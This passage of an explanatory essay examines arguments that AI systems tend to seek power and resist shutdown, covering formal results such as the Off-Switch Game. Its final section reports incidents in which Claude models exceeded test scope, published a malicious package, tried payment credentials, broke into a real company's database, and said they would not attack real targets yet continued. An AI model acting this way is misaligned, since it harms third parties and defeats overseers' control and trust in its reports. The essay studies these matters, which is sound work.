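*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument. It defines the power of a state as how well an ideal agent could do from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off gets the reward for that state, which averages 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a neighboring state and remain there can get the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

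The main results concern which actions are best for most reward functions. Suppose a robot that maximizes its long-run average reward can either switch itself off for good or enter a hall that leads to nine rooms, any one of which it can settle in permanently. Across all the ways to assign ten different rewards to the nine rooms and the off state, each place gets the highest reward equally often, so entering the hall is best in nine cases out of ten. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, if the possibilities that follow one action include a relabeled copy of those that follow another, the first action is best for at least as many reward functions as the second.

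The theorem counts reward functions, and the count doesn't depend on how confident an observer is in any one of them. Turner and colleagues point out that their results still apply when we know which reward function the agent will optimize, but the claim is then about shuffled versions of that function. An observer who is certain that the robot ranks being off above every room should expect it to switch itself off, even though nine in ten shuffled versions of its reward function would have kept it running. The count is most useful to an observer who knows nothing about the goal and becomes less useful as her posterior narrows, so it can't show that a narrow posterior is a sign of danger.

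Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much about real systems from the count. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder multiplies the number of bad arrangements without making any of them more likely. Whether a system could easily have had shuffled values depends on how it acquired its values, and the theorem does not model learning or training.

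He also shows that the count depends on how one divides up the states. His example replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the robot can never leave, in each of which it counts sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and there are still nine rooms, 90 deals out of 99 favor entering Dreamland. One possible conclusion is that designers can neutralize such a robot by building it a Dreamland. The other is that any sensible robot would treat the 90 states as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behavior. Splitting one goal into ten versions raises the same problem, because it changes the numbers without changing the robot.

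The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly chosen desires and found weaker tendencies than Bostrom's argument suggests. According to Clark, Gallow finds that such agents are somewhat biased toward preserving their desires and toward choices that leave them more choices later, but thinks we should give no better than even odds that such an agent will promote its own survival. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

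### When more power is always better

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim. He treats a situation as the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it makes available. He then considers an agent that maximizes the expected value of a randomly generated utility function. The random process must not favor any outcome in advance or rule out any utility function, and it must practically never produce an agent indifferent to everything.

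Tarsney proves that the random agent is more likely to choose one situation than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. The agent is practically certain to choose the situation if it enlarges the set of lotteries in every direction. Survival usually meets the first condition, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly what would have happened if it had died. Gathering free information does too, since the agent can always ignore what it learns.

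Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his results also show when an agent will make sacrifices to gain power. Suppose an agent values its present situation at 0.5, a more powerful one at 0.6, and the result of a failed attempt to gain that power at 0. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below one in six. Working out how large a risk a particular agent would accept, however, requires knowing its utilities.

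Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no ranking by power that predicts what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent can have one of two kinds of influence over them:

| | Rule out one outcome, the rest equally likely | Raise one outcome to 1/2, the rest 1/6 each |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three of the four outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
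| Agent that likes only one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each number is the highest probability of an outcome the agent likes. An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad result, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good result. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power works for all such agents.

He thinks the convergence argument is more predictive when a system has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. That would tempt most agents, unless they already expect to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. The argument predicts much less in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life. An observer who has identified a dominant goal can fill some of these gaps by working out whether the system is hard to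 satisfy and what power would be worth to it, which may raise or lower her estimate of the risk.

### Restraints that ordinary behavior doesn't reveal

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many such agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Arguments that power-seeking will lead to catastrophe need the third claim, but Turner and colleagues' theorems are mostly about keeping options open, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents will gather resources at others' expense.

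Thorstad expects AI systems to be misaligned to some degree. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned but not dangerous. To be a threat to humanity, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that the gain outweighs that concern. A single-minded system fits this description, because if it values only green tea, it gives no weight to human disempowerment.

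But an observer can't infer such single-mindedness from a dominant goal in everyday behavior. Someone who watched Thorstad only at work might find that "he wants to be paid" predicts most of what he does. His objection to robbing banks would explain almost none of his behavior, because the opportunity rarely arises. A measure of how well goals predict ordinary behavior gives little weight to a value that matters only in rare situations, even if that value prevents a disaster. Testing for such a value requires a situation in which it and the dominant goal would lead to different actions.

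Asking the system is easier but less reliable. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognize the right response, but not that the same considerations would govern its actions during a long task.

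Some values also restrain one kind of behavior but not another. Clark considers a system whose goal requires that humanity flourish. Destroying humanity would defeat that goal, but making the few people who supervise the system less likely to intervene might not, because on many accounts of welfare almost nobody would be worse off. It would work against the goal if the system also values people's control over their own affairs. Saying that a system cares about human welfare is therefore not precise enough to show whether it would accept correction.

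### Adding up the risk

An observer who is unsure of the goal can still estimate the risk. Let r(g) be the probability that a system with goal g will seek resources, influence or survival in a harmful way, in the setting where people plan to use it. Then

expected risk = Σ_g P(g) × r(g)

The entropy depends only on the probabilities P(g), so it can't determine this sum. The following examples use invented numbers:

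| Posterior over four goals | Risk of each goal | Effective number of goals | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.025 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.01, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.495 |
| 0.25 each | 0.5 each | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 each | 0.01 each | 4 | 0.01 |

The top two rows have the same concentration, but the expected risk is 20 times higher in the second. The bottom two rows are equally spread out, but their expected risks differ by a factor of 50. A dominant goal lowers the expected risk if it is safer than the alternatives and raises it if it is more dangerous.

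In the top row, the three unlikely goals together have a probability of only 0.03, but they contribute 0.015 of the 0.025 expected risk. Someone who reported only the best goal and its risk of 0.01 would leave out most of the expected risk. Omitting goals from the list can also understate the risk. If the observer sets aside a probability of 0.05 for "something I haven't thought of", with a risk of 0.3, the expected risk rises from 0.025 to 0.039.

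Equivalent goals are a harder problem because behavior can't determine how to divide the probability among them. Suppose two such goals have a combined posterior of 0.99. One is to do the assigned work, with a risk of 0.01, and the other is to do the assigned work until an opportunity for power arises, with a risk of 0.5. If the observer's prior favors the harmless goal by nine to one, the two goals together contribute 0.058 to the expected risk. If her prior is even, they contribute 0.25.

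The risk r(g) combines every condition except the first. Suppose the chance that a goal persists is 0.9, the chance that resources would then help is 0.8, the chance that the system can act on this is 0.5, and the chance that nothing holds it back is 0.1. If each chance is conditional on the ones before it, the risk is their product, 0.036. Raising the observer's confidence in this goal from 0.5 to 1 doubles the goal's contribution to the expected risk. Removing the system's restraints, so that the last chance rises from 0.1 to 0.9, multiplies that contribution by nine.

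Unlike the lead or the entropy, the expected risk stays the same when the observer splits a goal into equally risky versions and divides its prior among them. But it depends on whether the probabilities describe the observer's uncertainty or variation in the system's goals. If the observer gives 0.97 to a safe goal and 0.03 to dangerous ones, a system with a fixed goal will most likely never pursue a dangerous one. If the system instead draws a new goal for each task and picks a dangerous one 3 percent of the time, it has a 95 percent chance of pursuing one at least once in 100 tasks. However, a goal that lasts for only one task leaves the system little time to gather resources.

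### A robot that is unsure of its own objective

A system may also be uncertain about its own objective, which has different consequences from the observer's uncertainty. This normally doesn't affect its behavior, because an agent that can't learn more about its rewards acts exactly as it would if it were certain of their average. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an off switch can change this, because a person's decision to use it gives the agent information about its rewards.

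A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It wants whatever is best for her but doesn't know U. It can act at once and prevent her from interfering, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the robot believes that U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the human knows U and chooses sensibly, she allows the action only when it is good, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, which is 4 more than acting at once.

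In general, for a human who always chooses correctly, the gain over the robot's next best option is

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

where E[ ] means the average. The first quantity is what the robot gains over switching itself off, and the second is the harm it avoids compared with acting at once. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. If it is certain either way, the gain is zero.

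A robot that is certain of U has no reason to disable the switch if the human never makes mistakes, but it can have a reason if the human does. Let p be the robot's confidence that U is 10 rather than −10, and let the human choose wrongly 10 percent of the time.

| Robot's confidence, p | Act at once | Wait, perfect human | Wait, human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
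| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With the fallible human, waiting is worth 10 × (p − 0.1) and acting is worth 10 × (2p − 1), so the robot waits only while its confidence is below 0.9. In this example, it defers as long as it rates the human's judgment as more reliable than its own.

A robot sometimes shouldn't defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the same reasoning is dangerous if the robot is overconfident. A robot that is 95% confident when it should be 60% confident will act immediately, even though acting is really worth 2 and waiting is worth 5. The incentive to defer also weakens as the robot learns what the human wants, because its uncertainty shrinks. As Clark points out, though, even an agent that is certain of its goal can have reason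 to defer to oversight if it expects people to catch its mistakes in pursuing that goal.

The result also depends on the robot's objective being what is best for the human, and on her decision reflecting whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 at p = 0.6, and the robot would do better to act. The game has one human, one robot and one decision, with no deception and no penalty for disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave most complications beyond this to later work. The result does not show that current AI systems are uncertain about their objectives in the way it requires.

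An observer's uncertainty about a robot's goal can be very different from the robot's own uncertainty. An observer might be 99 percent sure that a robot is trying to do whatever its user wants, while the robot is still unsure what that is. She has found a dominant goal, and it gives the robot a reason to accept correction. Another observer might have no idea which of four goals a robot has, but know that the robot has no doubts and gives people's objections no weight. Her posterior over the four goals has maximum entropy, and she has more reason to worry that the robot will resist being switched off.

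### What an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose objective covers only some of what its user cares about, in a world with limited resources. It gives exact conditions under which pursuing any such objective indefinitely makes the user arbitrarily worse off.

Suppose a robot has ten hours to divide between cleaning and repairs. The user values x hours of cleaning and y hours of repairs at ln x + ln y, but the robot's objective counts only cleaning. An even split is worth 3.22 to the user. With nine hours of cleaning the value falls to 2.20, with 9.9 hours to −0.01, and with 9.99 hours to −2.30. It falls without limit as repair time approaches zero, although the robot gains almost nothing from the last few minutes. If the user valued the two at √x + √y instead, the loss would be limited, since ten hours of cleaning would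 still be worth 3.16, compared with 4.47 for the even split.

The robot neglects repairs only because they take time it could spend cleaning, and nothing in its objective protects them. This is the most direct way a system with a single goal can be dangerous. Still, the number of goals matters less than what they leave out. If the user has ten concerns and the robot's objective covers nine, the robot may sacrifice the tenth in the same way, even though an observer would call it balanced.

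Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the user can do better if the objective covers everything the user cares about, or if the user can update it over time. Updating works only if the robot permits it. In the off-switch game, a robot that was sure of its objective and doubted the human's judgment had a reason to refuse.

### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

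In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, so that its target would install it. Publishing required an account with an email address, and the model believed it needed a phone number to get the address. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

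The money, the phone number and the credentials were all means to the assigned task. Every condition on the list was met on a small scale, even though someone else had set the system's goal and it lasted only for the exercise. Instrumental behavior of this kind therefore doesn't require a secret or long-term goal. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task in any of the four incidents, and no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. The incidents are evidence that a model may take resources and access to complete its task, but not that these models were seeking survival or lasting influence.

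Later tests suggest that the models differed mainly in restraint. Anthropic ran simulated versions of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. "Solve the exercise" would probably be the dominant goal for all three models in an ordinary exercise, so a measure of concentration taken there could easily miss this difference. The percentages are probably higher than in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. The models also took these actions only when they thought, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

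It is also unclear how far a goal explains what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic replayed parts of the original run with a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A tendency to continue whatever it was already doing predicts this pattern at least as well as a goal of getting the flag does. Another of the four models, an internal research model, had lost access to its target partway through. When Anthropic replayed that moment and offered a way to abandon the task without penalty, the model took it every time within four turns, whereas a system pursuing only the flag would have kept looking.

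This model's answers also show why GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumors is weak evidence. Anthropic asked the research model 300 times whether it would continue if it were certain that its target was real. It indicated 225 times that it would not attack a real target, but in 210 of those cases it then carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing its plan.

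The four cases can't show how common such behavior is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, but most of those transcripts came from settings with no comparable opportunity. The assessment also leaves out an incident that AISI reported in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in that test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions.
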